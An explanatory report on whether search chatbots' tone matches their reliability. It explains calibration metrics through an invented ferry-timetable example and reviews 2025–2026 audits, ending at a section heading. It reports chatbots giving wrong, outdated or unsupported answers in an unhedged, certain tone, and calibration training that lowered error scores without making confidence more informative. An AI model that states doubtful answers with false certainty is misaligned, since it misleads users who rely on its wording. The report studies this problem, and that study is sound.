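# Matching a search chatbot's tone to its reliability

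## What it means for tone to match reliability

A search-integrated chatbot queries the web, reads some of the results and writes one answer from them, usually with links. The answer is ordinary prose, which conveys a degree of certainty whether or not anyone designed it to. "The museum opens at nine" sounds more certain than "The museum probably opens at nine". Tone matches reliability when the certainty in the wording agrees with how often answers of that kind are right. Measuring the match takes some care, because people use "confidence" for three different quantities, and because a system can score perfectly on the most common measure while giving its readers no useful signal.

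### How a search chatbot produces an answer

*Web search tool*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for developers using its Claude models, outlines one such process. The model first determines from the prompt whether to search. If it does, Anthropic's servers run the searches and return the results, sometimes several times within one request. The model then writes a final response with cited sources. It also generates the search queries, as The Decoder's *Anthropic adds web search to Claude API for real-time data and research* describes, so a badly aimed query can keep the decisive page out of the answer. A newer version of the tool lets the model write and run code that filters the results before they reach the context window, the text that the model works from.

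Researchers call this general design retrieval-augmented generation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, write it down compactly. A retriever $R$ takes a question $q$ and a collection of documents $D$ and returns $k$ passages; the model takes the question and the passages and returns an answer $\hat a$ with a stated confidence $\hat c$:

$$P = R(q, D) = \{p_1, \dots, p_k\}, \qquad (\hat a, \hat c) = f(q, P)$$

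In their experiments $\hat c$ is a percentage. Where a chatbot gives no number, the wording has to do that job.

The rest of this report uses an invented example. One winter, a passenger asks a search chatbot, "Does the 18:40 ferry run on Sundays?" The search returns three pages. The ferry operator's timetable page lists the sailing on Sundays but is undated. A travel blog gives the same answer, which its author copied from the operator's page. A recent article in a local paper reports that the operator has suspended its winter sailings.

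Liu and colleagues sort retrieved passages by their relation to the true answer. Gold passages support it, counterfactual passages support a wrong one, relevant passages share the topic without settling the question, and irrelevant passages are unrelated to the question. If the local article is correct, it is the gold passage here, and the two pages that point to "yes" are counterfactual. If the operator has quietly resumed its sailings, the labels swap. The chatbot can't assign these labels because, unlike a researcher, it has no answer key. Counting pages doesn't help either, since the two that point to "yes" have a single origin.

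### Reliability and three kinds of confidence

*Reliability* is how often answers of a given kind are right. It describes a class of answers, since any single answer is either right or wrong. The choice of class matters because a chatbot might be right about timetables 95% of the time, but far less often when an undated timetable conflicts with recent news.

*Internal confidence* is the probability that an answer is right, as implied by the model's internal workings. Researchers estimate it from token probabilities, repeated sampling or hidden states. *Stated confidence* is the certainty that the answer expresses, in numbers or words. *Perceived confidence* is how likely the reader thinks the answer is to be right after reading it, which depends partly on the links, the layout and the reader's own knowledge.

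Suppose the chatbot answers, "Yes, the 18:40 runs on Sundays", and links to the ferry operator. In this example, 14 of 20 repeated runs produce "yes", for an internal confidence of 70%. Most readers would take such flat wording to mean about 95%, and the passenger, who notices the official link, feels 99% sure. Yet answers given despite this kind of conflict are right half the time. The ferry and the numbers are invented, but experiments have found a gap at every step.

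A model's internal confidence can be higher or lower than its reliability. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared two image classifiers. A five-layer network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but had an average confidence well above its accuracy. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured internal confidence from token probabilities. They found that GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 were overconfident on multiple-choice questions, but a GPT-4o model was somewhat underconfident on short trivia questions.

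A model's stated confidence doesn't match its internal confidence when it gives conflicting answers to a repeated question and hedges none of them. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern even in strong models. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024), five models from OpenAI and Google answered factual questions with a standard prompt. None expressed any uncertainty, although resampling showed that answers to some questions varied substantially.

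Readers may also come away more or less confident in an answer than its wording warrants. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants how likely a model's answer was to be right, and varied the opening hedge and the length of the explanation that followed. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Single words are also imprecise. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, cite research in which people used and understood "possible" to mean probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%.

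Gaps can also cancel each other out. A reader who has learned to discount everything a chatbot says may trust an overconfident answer about the right amount, but would then underrate answers from a better-calibrated system. So even when perceived confidence matches reliability, the steps in between may be faulty, and fixing one of them can make the match worse for a while.

### Calibration and the expected calibration error

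Calibration is the match between confidence and reliability. Guo and colleagues give the standard definition of perfect calibration:

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

If a chatbot gives 100 answers with 80% confidence in each, 80 of them should be right. This definition applies to any of the three kinds of confidence, so it helps to check which kind a figure describes.

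No finite test can check the equation at every possible value of $p$, so researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence (ten bins of equal width is a common choice) and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

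Here $N$ is the number of answers, $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $\text{acc}$ and $\text{conf}$ are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin.

A hypothetical chatbot gives 100 answers. It expresses 90% confidence in 80 of them, and 60 of those are right, so its accuracy is 75%, which is 15 percentage points below its stated confidence. It expresses 60% confidence in the other 20, and 12 of those are right, so its accuracy is 60% and matches its stated confidence.

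$$\text{ECE} = 0.8 \times 0.15 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.12$$

The result depends on the binning. If all 20 of the answers at 60% had been right, two bins would give an ECE of 0.20, but one large bin would give 0.04, because the overconfidence in one group and the underconfidence in the other would partly cancel. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) lists this dependence as a limit of ECE and adds that when accuracy is high, uniformly high confidence produces a deceptively low error. A chatbot that is right 96% of the time and states 99% confidence in every answer has an ECE of 0.03, but its readers still can't tell which four answers in a hundred are wrong.

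### The Brier score

The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ of each answer and its outcome $z_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

In the invented case, each of the 60 right answers given at 90% confidence adds $0.1^2$ to the total, and each of the 20 wrong ones adds $0.9^2$. At 60% confidence, each of the 12 right answers adds $0.4^2$, and each of the 8 wrong ones adds $0.6^2$. The total is 21.6, and dividing it by the 100 answers gives a score of 0.216, where lower is better. The 20 wrong answers given at 90% confidence make up three quarters of the total.

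The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a scoring rule that would not tempt forecasters to report something other than what they thought. Squaring achieves this. If an answer has a true probability $p$ of being right and the system states $c$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$$

The first term does not depend on the statement, and the second vanishes only when $c = p$. Exaggeration costs points on average, and so does excessive modesty. (Brier summed over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his figures run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones.)

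The same algebra splits the score of a whole set of answers into a calibration part and what *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) calls refinement. In the invented case, the calibration part is $0.8 \times 0.15^2 = 0.018$. The remaining 0.198 is refinement, which arises because each confidence level contains both right and wrong answers, and relabelling the levels cannot remove it.

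### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose a second chatbot gives the same 100 answers but states 72% confidence in each. Since 72 of the 100 are right, its ECE is zero. Its Brier score is $0.72 \times 0.28 = 0.202$, also better than the first chatbot's 0.216. Yet its stated confidence doesn't help a reader tell which answers to doubt. The first chatbot's confidence helped a little, because its 60% answers were wrong somewhat more often than its 90% answers.

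The constant score lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

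An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation of right and wrong answers, and 0.5 means none. Counting a tie as half a win is a convention, and it matters when a system uses only a few levels of confidence. The formula printed by Steyvers and colleagues counts only strict wins, so taken literally it would give an AUROC of 0 to a system that always expresses the same confidence. The first chatbot has 72 right answers and 28 wrong ones, which make 2,016 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 480 pairs, the lower in 240 and the same in 1,296, for an AUROC of 0.56.

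The table sets four invented chatbots side by side. Each gives 100 answers, of which 72 are right.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 answers at 90% (60 right), 20 at 60% (12 right) | 0.12 | 0.216 | 0.56 |
| 100 answers at 72% | 0 | 0.202 | 0.50 |
| 80 answers at 75% (60 right), 20 at 60% (12 right) | 0 | 0.198 | 0.56 |
| 60 answers at 95% (57 right), 40 at 37.5% (15 right) | 0 | 0.122 | 0.84 |

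ECE is the same for the last three chatbots. The Brier score differs among them, although it is nearly the same for the second and the third. Only the last chatbot gives its readers much to act on. Brier had already pointed out that good agreement between forecast and observed frequencies of rain does not show how useful the forecasts are, and that the most useful ones are generally near the extremes.

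Real systems drift towards giving every answer the same confidence score. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) reports that some calibration methods lowered ECE by reducing confidence across all questions, with little effect on discrimination. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a reward for calibrated confidence. Its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise, because the training had mostly shifted probability among a few commonly used confidence values until the average confidence matched the model's accuracy.

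In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) estimate how many right answers a system with weak discrimination must withhold to reduce its errors. They simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, with nearly perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.71, within the 0.70 to 0.85 range they found in the literature on factual questions. To cut the error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding the least confident answers, the system had to withhold 52% of its right answers. Better calibration could not have helped, because the system was already almost perfectly calibrated.

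A score can also have a high AUROC without helping a reader choose between two answers to the same question. *Calibration Is Not Enough*, a 2026 paper, simulates a score that reflects only the difficulty of each question and ignores the answer. The score achieves perfect ECE, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. For the ferry question, it would give "yes" and "no" the same number. It still has some value for a reader because it separates easy questions from hard ones.

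### Faithfulness

Calibration and discrimination both compare confidence with the truth. Faithfulness compares stated confidence with internal confidence, whether or not the answer is right. Yona and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, split a response into its assertions $A_1, \dots, A_n$ and average the gaps:

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\text{dec}(A_i) - \text{conf}(A_i)\bigr|$$

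The term $\text{conf}(A_i)$ is the model's internal confidence in the assertion $A_i$. The term $\text{dec}(A_i)$, for decisiveness, is the probability that a reader would assign to the assertion based only on the response. Both too much and too little hedging lower the score.

The flat "yes" about the ferry has a decisiveness of 0.95 and an internal confidence of 0.70, so its faithfulness is 0.75. If the chatbot instead answers "The operator has an 18:40 ferry, and it runs on Sundays", with the same decisiveness for both assertions but an internal confidence of 0.95 in the first and 0.70 in the second, the gaps are 0 and 0.25. Faithfulness rises to 0.875, although the passenger is no better off. Because the formula averages the gaps, safe assertions offset the one that matters, and a long answer can score well even when its only doubtful claim is unhedged.

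To compare models, the 2024 paper averages faithfulness evenly over all levels of internal confidence, so a model that is always fully decisive scores 0.5, as does one that hedges at random. With the standard prompt, the five models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. With instructions to express uncertainty, the best score rose to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on questions about obscure entities, but the link between hedging and internal confidence stayed weak. In 2026, Yona and colleagues still give 0.5 to 0.7 as the typical range for leading models.

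They also argue that faithfulness is more attainable, because perfect discrimination would require information about the world that a model may not have, whereas faithfulness requires only that the wording match a signal already inside the model. The argument is plausible, but it leaves out a major problem for search chatbots, whose internal confidence depends partly on the pages they retrieve. If the operator's page and its copy on the blog push internal confidence in "yes" up to 95%, a flat "yes" is perfectly faithful and may still leave the passenger on the pier. Faithfulness is useful to the extent that internal confidence tracks reliability.

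### What the ferry passenger needs

The passenger asks one question and never sees the averages. A chatbot with an ECE of zero over thousands of questions may still answer that question in the wrong tone. A standing notice that the chatbot can make mistakes is no substitute for the right tone, because, like the constant 72%, it is the same for every answer, good or bad.

A useful answer would say that the Sunday sailing is in real doubt because the operator's timetable lists it but has no date, and a recent local article reports a winter suspension. The blog should not count as a second confirmation. A bare "60%" would be better than a flat "yes", but it would not tell the passenger what to check. Yona and colleagues argue more generally that a single number is insufficient, because a system can be uncertain for quite different reasons, and the right hedge depends on the reason. Here the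 doubt comes from a conflict between the undated timetable and the newer article, which a call to the operator could settle.

The link needs the same care. "Yes", with a link to the timetable, is a supported claim, meaning that the cited page backs it, but it can still be false if the page is out of date. Wrongly expecting a ferry is also worse than wrongly expecting none. A passenger who wrongly expects the 18:40 may be stranded for the night, while one who wrongly expects no ferry may take an earlier one or make a needless phone call. So the answer can be useful without settling the question if it leaves the passenger doubtful enough to call before setting out.

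## How often search chatbots are wrong and whether they say so

An auditor can check whether a search chatbot's answer was right, whether the cited page supports it, and whether the wording showed any doubt. A supported answer can still be wrong. The timetable supports the flat "yes" about the ferry, for example, even if that answer is wrong. To learn whether tone matches reliability, an auditor has to record both correctness and doubt for every answer, then check whether wrong answers carry more hedges than right ones. Few audits of real products do this. Most measure accuracy or support, and news reports often confuse the two.

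### Wrong answers that sounded certain

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools: ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and its paid version Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, and xAI's Grok-2 and Grok-3. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in total. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results, and they judged the responses by hand.

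*AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025) found that the tools together got more than 60% of queries wrong, from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok-3. Most of them rarely used phrases such as "it's possible" or said that they could not find the article. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, but it signalled doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer, so at least 119 of its errors (89%) came with no sign of doubt. In the center's earlier test of ChatGPT alone, which Columbia Journalism Review published in November 2024, ChatGPT gave 153 partly or wholly wrong responses and hedged in only seven.

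The paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok-3, gave more right answers and more wrong answers than their free counterparts, mainly because they tended to give a definite answer instead of declining. Copilot declined more questions than it answered, although none of the 20 publishers blocked its crawler (the program that fetches web pages for it). An error rate alone doesn't distinguish these habits, because a tool that declines every question makes no errors.

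The task was unusual because few people ask a chatbot to identify a passage. The researchers also ran each excerpt only once per tool, and some publishers had blocked some of the crawlers. The answer was itself a source, so the test hardly separates whether an answer is correct from whether its source supports it. The 60% is therefore a poor guide to how often these tools were wrong about anything else, and xAI and OpenAI have since replaced the models. The finding about tone is more reliable, because a tool that can't find an article can still say so, however hard the search was.

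In an older audit, *How Generative AI Chatbots Responded to Questions and Fact-checks*, Simon, Fletcher and Nielsen (2024) collected 300 answers to 100 questions about that year's UK general election and also looked at how direct the answers were. ChatGPT-4o and Perplexity usually answered directly, while Gemini often declined to answer.

### Right answers whose links do not fully support them

Google's AI Overviews are summaries shown above the ordinary search results. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to check them, and the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) reprints the resulting article. Oumi used questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions with known answers. According to Oumi's own account, software ran a Google search for each question, took a screenshot of the overview and collected the passages behind its links. One AI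 model checked whether the overview answered the question correctly. Another, Oumi's HallOumi++, checked whether the linked passages supported each claim.

Oumi analysed 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Google was using its Gemini 2 model for the hardest questions, and again in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3. The accuracy of Google's answers rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of answers whose links did not fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%.

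The Times article and The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* give the second pair of figures as shares of the *correct* answers, but Sims's TechSpot article, *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day*, gives them as shares of all searches. Oumi's own numbers fit the first reading. It found 91% of the February overviews correct and 39% both correct and fully supported, so about 57% of the correct ones lacked full support, which matches the reported 56% allowing for rounding.

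Multiplying through gives shares of all overviews:

| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, every claim supported | 54% | 40% |
| Correct, at least one claim unsupported | 31% | 51% |
| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

So a reader in February was less likely to get a wrong answer, but also less likely to get a correct answer that the links fully confirmed.

Oumi judged an overview correct if it answered the question correctly, but "fully supported" only if the linked sources backed every claim in it. One unsupported detail was therefore enough to fail an otherwise sound answer. In February, 67% of individual claims had support. Oumi's published figures, including the 56%, don't show how often the links failed to back the main answer.

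Some of the errors resemble the ferry case. Google's overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the correct year is 1986. It linked to a Facebook page that did not mention the opening, a travel blog with inexact information and a Wikipedia article that gave both years. A careful answer would have mentioned the conflict. In another case, the overview linked to the right page, the Classical Music Hall of Fame's list of inductees, but still stated there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction.

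### Google's objections and the limits of AI grading

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study "has serious holes", objecting that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Both objections have some merit. If the answer key is wrong, a grader will mark some right answers as errors. The Decoder adds that OpenAI selected SimpleQA questions that at least one AI model had failed, which raises error rates. But OpenAI meant the questions for models without internet access, and looking up an answer should be easier than remembering it. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time without search.

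Oumi replied that Google prefers a checked subset of the questions, and that Gemini models' scores on the two sets differ by only about 3%. That answers the complaint about wrong answer keys fairly well, but not the complaint about realism, since both sets consist of trivia.

The grading is a bigger worry. Oumi checked its AI judges by hand on small samples, in one case 25 accurate overviews, where it put HallOumi's errors at 0% of one kind and about 3% of the other. (It names GPT-5 as the judge of correctness in one place and GPT-4 in another.) It then adjusted its results for the judges' error rates, but a sample of 25 doesn't pin those rates down well, and an all-or-nothing measure magnifies small mistakes. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 3% of supported claims. For an overview with twelve claims, all of them supported, the chance of at least one false alarm is

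$$1 - 0.97^{12} \approx 0.31$$

Without an adjustment, nearly a third of such overviews would fail.

There is independent evidence that HallOumi tends to miss support that exists. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) audited health answers with a public version of HallOumi, different from Oumi's HallOumi++, and compared its verdicts with those of human coders on 100 statements. The two agreed on 81, and in 16 of the 19 disagreements the humans found support that HallOumi had missed.

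Oumi also showed its judge only the passages that Google's links pointed to, along with page titles and addresses. Gemini may have used other parts of those pages, or pages that Google did not list. Oumi left out overviews if it could not locate all the linked passages, so the support figures are probably based on fewer than 4,326 searches.

Most of these problems affect each figure more than the change between them. Both rounds used the same questions, and a harsh grader would have been harsh in October too. The rise from 37% to 56% is therefore hard to explain by these problems, unless the February overviews were longer and so gave the grader more claims to reject.

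### One claim in nine, or more than half of overviews

Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reported in November that the cited sources did not support one in nine claims in AI Overviews. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found a matching 11.0% in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. They ran 55,393 trending searches on Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and 7,583 returned an overview. An AI model split the overviews into separate claims and compared 98,020 of them with the full text of the cited pages. For 7.0% of the claims, no cited page mentioned the matter. A cited page contradicted another 2.7% of the claims, and the cited pages disagreed with each other about 1.4%.

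The same data look much worse when counted by overview instead of by claim. Only 41.9% of the overviews had support for every claim, so 58% contained at least one unsupported claim. Both rates are correct, and the rate per overview is higher mostly because the median overview had twelve claims. If unsupported claims were scattered at random, only about a quarter of twelve-claim overviews would have none, so unsupported claims seem to cluster in some overviews.

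The checking was stronger here than in Oumi's study. Human annotators agreed with 98 of 100 sampled verdicts, and in both disagreements the AI model's verdict was too lenient. But the software did not read social media and video pages, which overviews often cite. If those pages supported every claim they could have, the rate would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Some accurate claims about live information also looked unsupported because the source had changed, as when the temperature on a weather page was different by the time the software fetched it. For this mix of searches, the true rate is probably somewhat below 11.0%.

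Xu and colleagues did not test whether the claims were true, or how certain they sounded.

Agnoli and colleagues measured both how accurate answers were and how well their citations supported them. In September 2026 they submitted 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test whose questions come with doctors' criteria for a good answer. After correcting for HallOumi's errors, they estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements with a citation. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. The overview for a parent whose child had bumped their head included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages gave. The overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy under the doctors' criteria, and their accuracy was unrelated to how well the citations supported them. If that result holds more widely, checking a chatbot's citations is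 no substitute for checking whether its answers are accurate.

### Old facts stated as current

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, looked more directly at tone in its first benchmark report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (autumn 2026). The team put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked the responses to 22 of the questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. TRT Haber's Turkish news report on the study, *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, names the five chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok and dates the start to mid-July.

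The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately and reliably, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive ones. The errors tended to involve facts that had changed. On 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave £8.86 a week as the current rate of one asylum support payment, more than a year after £9.95 had replaced it. Several chatbots correctly said on some days that England last won a major football trophy in 2025, but said 2022 on others.

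The football question shows why a single answer can mislead even when a chatbot is often right. The chatbot answers 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. Someone who asks every day will notice the change and grow suspicious, but someone who asks only once has no sign of it.

Chatbots could also get arithmetic wrong. On 4 August, Gemini said that 12,210 migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. It had apparently subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from a total of 14,526 up to 1 August, so its figure for January to June wrongly included the arrivals of 1 August. A number this precise looks like an official statistic, but readers could have spotted the mistake if Gemini had shown the subtraction.

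Full Fact also found that several chatbots presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere, although some rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. These answers needed a limit on where the rule applies, such as "in England". With that limit, a confident tone would have been fine, but adding "probably" wouldn't have fixed the error.

Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, said the main problem was that answers arrived in the same confident tone whether they were right, out of date or about something that had not happened yet. This judgement deserves some weight because it comes from people who had read a great many answers, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. Full Fact scored the communication of uncertainty under "transparency", together with citing good sources, acknowledging limitations and separating fact from opinion, so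 a chatbot could score badly on transparency for reasons unrelated to hedging.

### Which audits measured tone

The same bundling occurs in a study of news answers published in October 2025 by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from public media in 18 countries evaluated answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to DW, the German broadcaster, the criteria included accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of fact from opinion. The journalists found serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers and major factual errors in 20%. Popular Information, an American newsletter, reports that about 45% of answers had at least one significant issue of any kind, and that 72% of Gemini's answers had sourcing issues.

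The 45% includes correct answers with misleading attributions, and the share of responses with major factual errors was less than half as large. TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* nevertheless presents the 45% as the share of responses that contain errors.

The table shows what each audit measured.

| Audit | When | Was the answer right? | Did the source support it? | Did the wording show doubt? |
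|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tow Center | February 2025 | Yes | Only as part of the answer | Yes, with a count for ChatGPT |
| EBU and BBC | Published October 2025 | Yes | Yes, under sourcing | Not among the criteria DW lists |
| Oumi | October 2025 and February 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Xu and colleagues | March and April 2026 | No | Yes | No |
| Full Fact | From July 2026, for ten weeks | Yes | Partly, under transparency | Yes, under transparency |
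| Agnoli and colleagues | September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Only as part of accuracy |

Agnoli and colleagues' accuracy score rewards hedging where the medical evidence is uncertain, so a low score may mean that a statement was false or that it was true but too firmly worded. Of the figures above, only the Tow Center's include counts of both errors and hedges. They are for models from early 2025, and they don't show how many of ChatGPT's 15 hedges were in wrong answers. If 10 were, its hedged answers would have been wrong about as often as the rest, because about two thirds of all its answers were wrong.

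### Why the error rates cannot be compared

It is tempting to line these numbers up by date and conclude that search chatbots went from over 60% wrong in early 2025 to 9% wrong in early 2026. They may well have improved a lot, but the comparison doesn't show it. An overall error rate is an average over kinds of question:

$$e = \sum_k w_k e_k$$

Here $e_k$ is the error rate on questions of kind $k$, and $w_k$ is the share of such questions in the test. A hypothetical chatbot that gets 3% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones wrong would have an error rate of 6.7% on a test where one question in ten is hard. The same chatbot would have an error rate of 36.3% on a test where nine in ten are hard.

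The results of real audits vary with the questions asked. In the EBU and BBC study, 53% of the answers to DW's own questions had significant issues, against about 45% overall. In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) published a separate analysis of chatbots' answers about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models repeated misinformation, some of it even after Full Fact had written about the claims. None had done so on the core claims in the benchmark.

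The widest gap is between two audits of the same product on the same broad topic in the same year. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of the claims in AI Overviews about health, while Agnoli and colleagues found support for 56.7% of cited statements. Xu and colleagues checked only 74 overviews, which came from trending searches, while Agnoli and colleagues used thousands of questions that were often long and clinically demanding. The audits also used different graders, and Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited, not just the pages cited for the particular statement, as Agnoli and colleagues did. Some of the gap may be a real difference between easy and hard health questions, but there is no way to tell how much.

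Comparisons are safer when the questions and the grader stay the same, as in Oumi's two rounds. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91% between those rounds, but the questions were trivia. None of these audits measured how often chatbots are wrong on timetable questions where the pages disagree, which is what the ferry passenger would need to know.

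## How search results raise the model's certainty

Search gives a chatbot evidence, and evidence can lower confidence as well as raise it. A passenger who finds a timetable that lists the 18:40 has reason to be more confident that it runs. A report of a winter suspension is a reason to be less confident. Bayes' rule gives the size of each change. Let the odds be the probability that the ferry runs divided by the probability that it doesn't. A page that lists the ferry multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio:

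$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{page lists the ferry} \mid \text{it runs})}{\Pr(\text{page lists the ferry} \mid \text{it does not run})}$$

An unrelated page is equally likely to turn up in both cases, so its ratio is 1 and it should leave confidence unchanged. This calculation gives a standard to compare language models with, though they don't carry it out. They can deviate from the standard at several points between the query and the finished answer, usually by being too certain.

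### Queries that miss the contrary evidence

Whether the search returns the local article depends on the model's query. "18:40 ferry Sunday timetable" shares most of its words with the operator's page and the blog. The local article is about a suspension and may never mention the 18:40, so "ferry winter service suspended" would be more likely to find it. If the model runs only the first query, it gets two pages that agree and nothing that suggests a problem.

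*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) examines how often search queries cause wrong answers. The current version covers August 2026 tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, each using its maker's search tool. Annotators sorted samples of wrong answers by whether the cause was a poor query, a poor source, or misuse of a good source. On questions about fixed past facts, poor queries caused roughly 50% to 60% of the failures, depending on the model, and misuse of good sources caused 11% to 17%.

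These percentages are rough at best. Kale describes a sample of 150 wrong answers per model, but GPT-5 got 90.7% of the 783 questions right, which leaves only about 73 wrong answers to sample. In one row of the results, the three causes add up to 106.8%. Still, misuse of good sources is the least common cause for every model, so most of the errors probably arose before the model had a useful page.

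### Pages that do not settle the question

A search engine nearly always returns something, but many results share a question's topic without answering it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of pages as sufficient if the information in them supports a plausible answer to the question. That answer need not be true, so a system can apply the definition without an answer key. The ferry timetable is sufficient on its own, even if it is out of date. Adding the local article makes the set insufficient, because the researchers count contradictory information as insufficient. A page can therefore make the set less sufficient even when it contains information that is important to the passenger.

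Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label the pages as sufficient or insufficient, after it had agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 test cases. In one set of questions, each requiring two to four linked facts, 55.4% came with insufficient pages. The larger models of the time (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5) did very well with sufficient pages but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when the pages were insufficient.

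Leading models still gave the right answer in 35% to 62% of the cases with insufficient pages, and the pattern persisted when the researchers left out questions that a model could answer from memory. A chatbot that abstained whenever the pages were insufficient would lose those correct answers. If it does answer, it needs to hedge clearly, because the answer has only a 35% to 62% chance of being right. The models are two years old and the rates have probably changed, but a chatbot can still err by abstaining too often or by sounding too certain.

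Liu and colleagues measured how unhelpful passages affect a model's stated confidence. They gave two open models with 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B) a passage that supported the right answer, then added two passages written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Average confidence rose when the added passages were on topic but unhelpful. It also rose when they were unrelated to the question, although such passages have a likelihood ratio of 1.

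Confidence also became less informative. Irrelevant passages lowered AUROC by 8.6% for the Llama model and 15.7% for the DeepSeek model, compared with 4.6% and 10.7% for on-topic passages. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models become falsely certain because of the sheer amount of text. Another possibility is that the right passage stands out more next to two obviously irrelevant ones. Under either explanation, the extra confidence was unwarranted, because calibration got worse. The right passage was always present in these tests, so they don't show what happens to confidence when every passage is unhelpful.

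### Out-of-date pages

An out-of-date page is harder to spot than an irrelevant one because it gives a definite answer that used to be right. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance each year that the operator changes its Sunday sailings. A timetable that was correct when posted has an 80% chance of being right after one year, but only a 51% chance after three ($0.8^3$), ignoring changes that later reverse. The page's wording stays the same, so without a date neither the model nor the passenger can tell which figure applies.

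Kale also tested the models on a second set of 288 questions, about facts that had changed since the models were trained, such as who currently holds a post. The models got 61% to 71% of these right, compared with 75% to 91% of the questions about fixed facts. Poor sources, which included outdated pages, caused 40% to 53% of the sampled failures, compared with 23% to 40% for fixed facts. The models did not run a search on 6% to 12.5% of the questions about changed facts, and got all of those wrong.

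When Kale instead gave each model a summary of the top two Google results, accuracy was between 85% and 91%. The exact figures may be wrong, given the problems with the paper's other tables. But if they are even roughly right, a simple search was usually enough to find the current answer.

### Copies counted as independent sources

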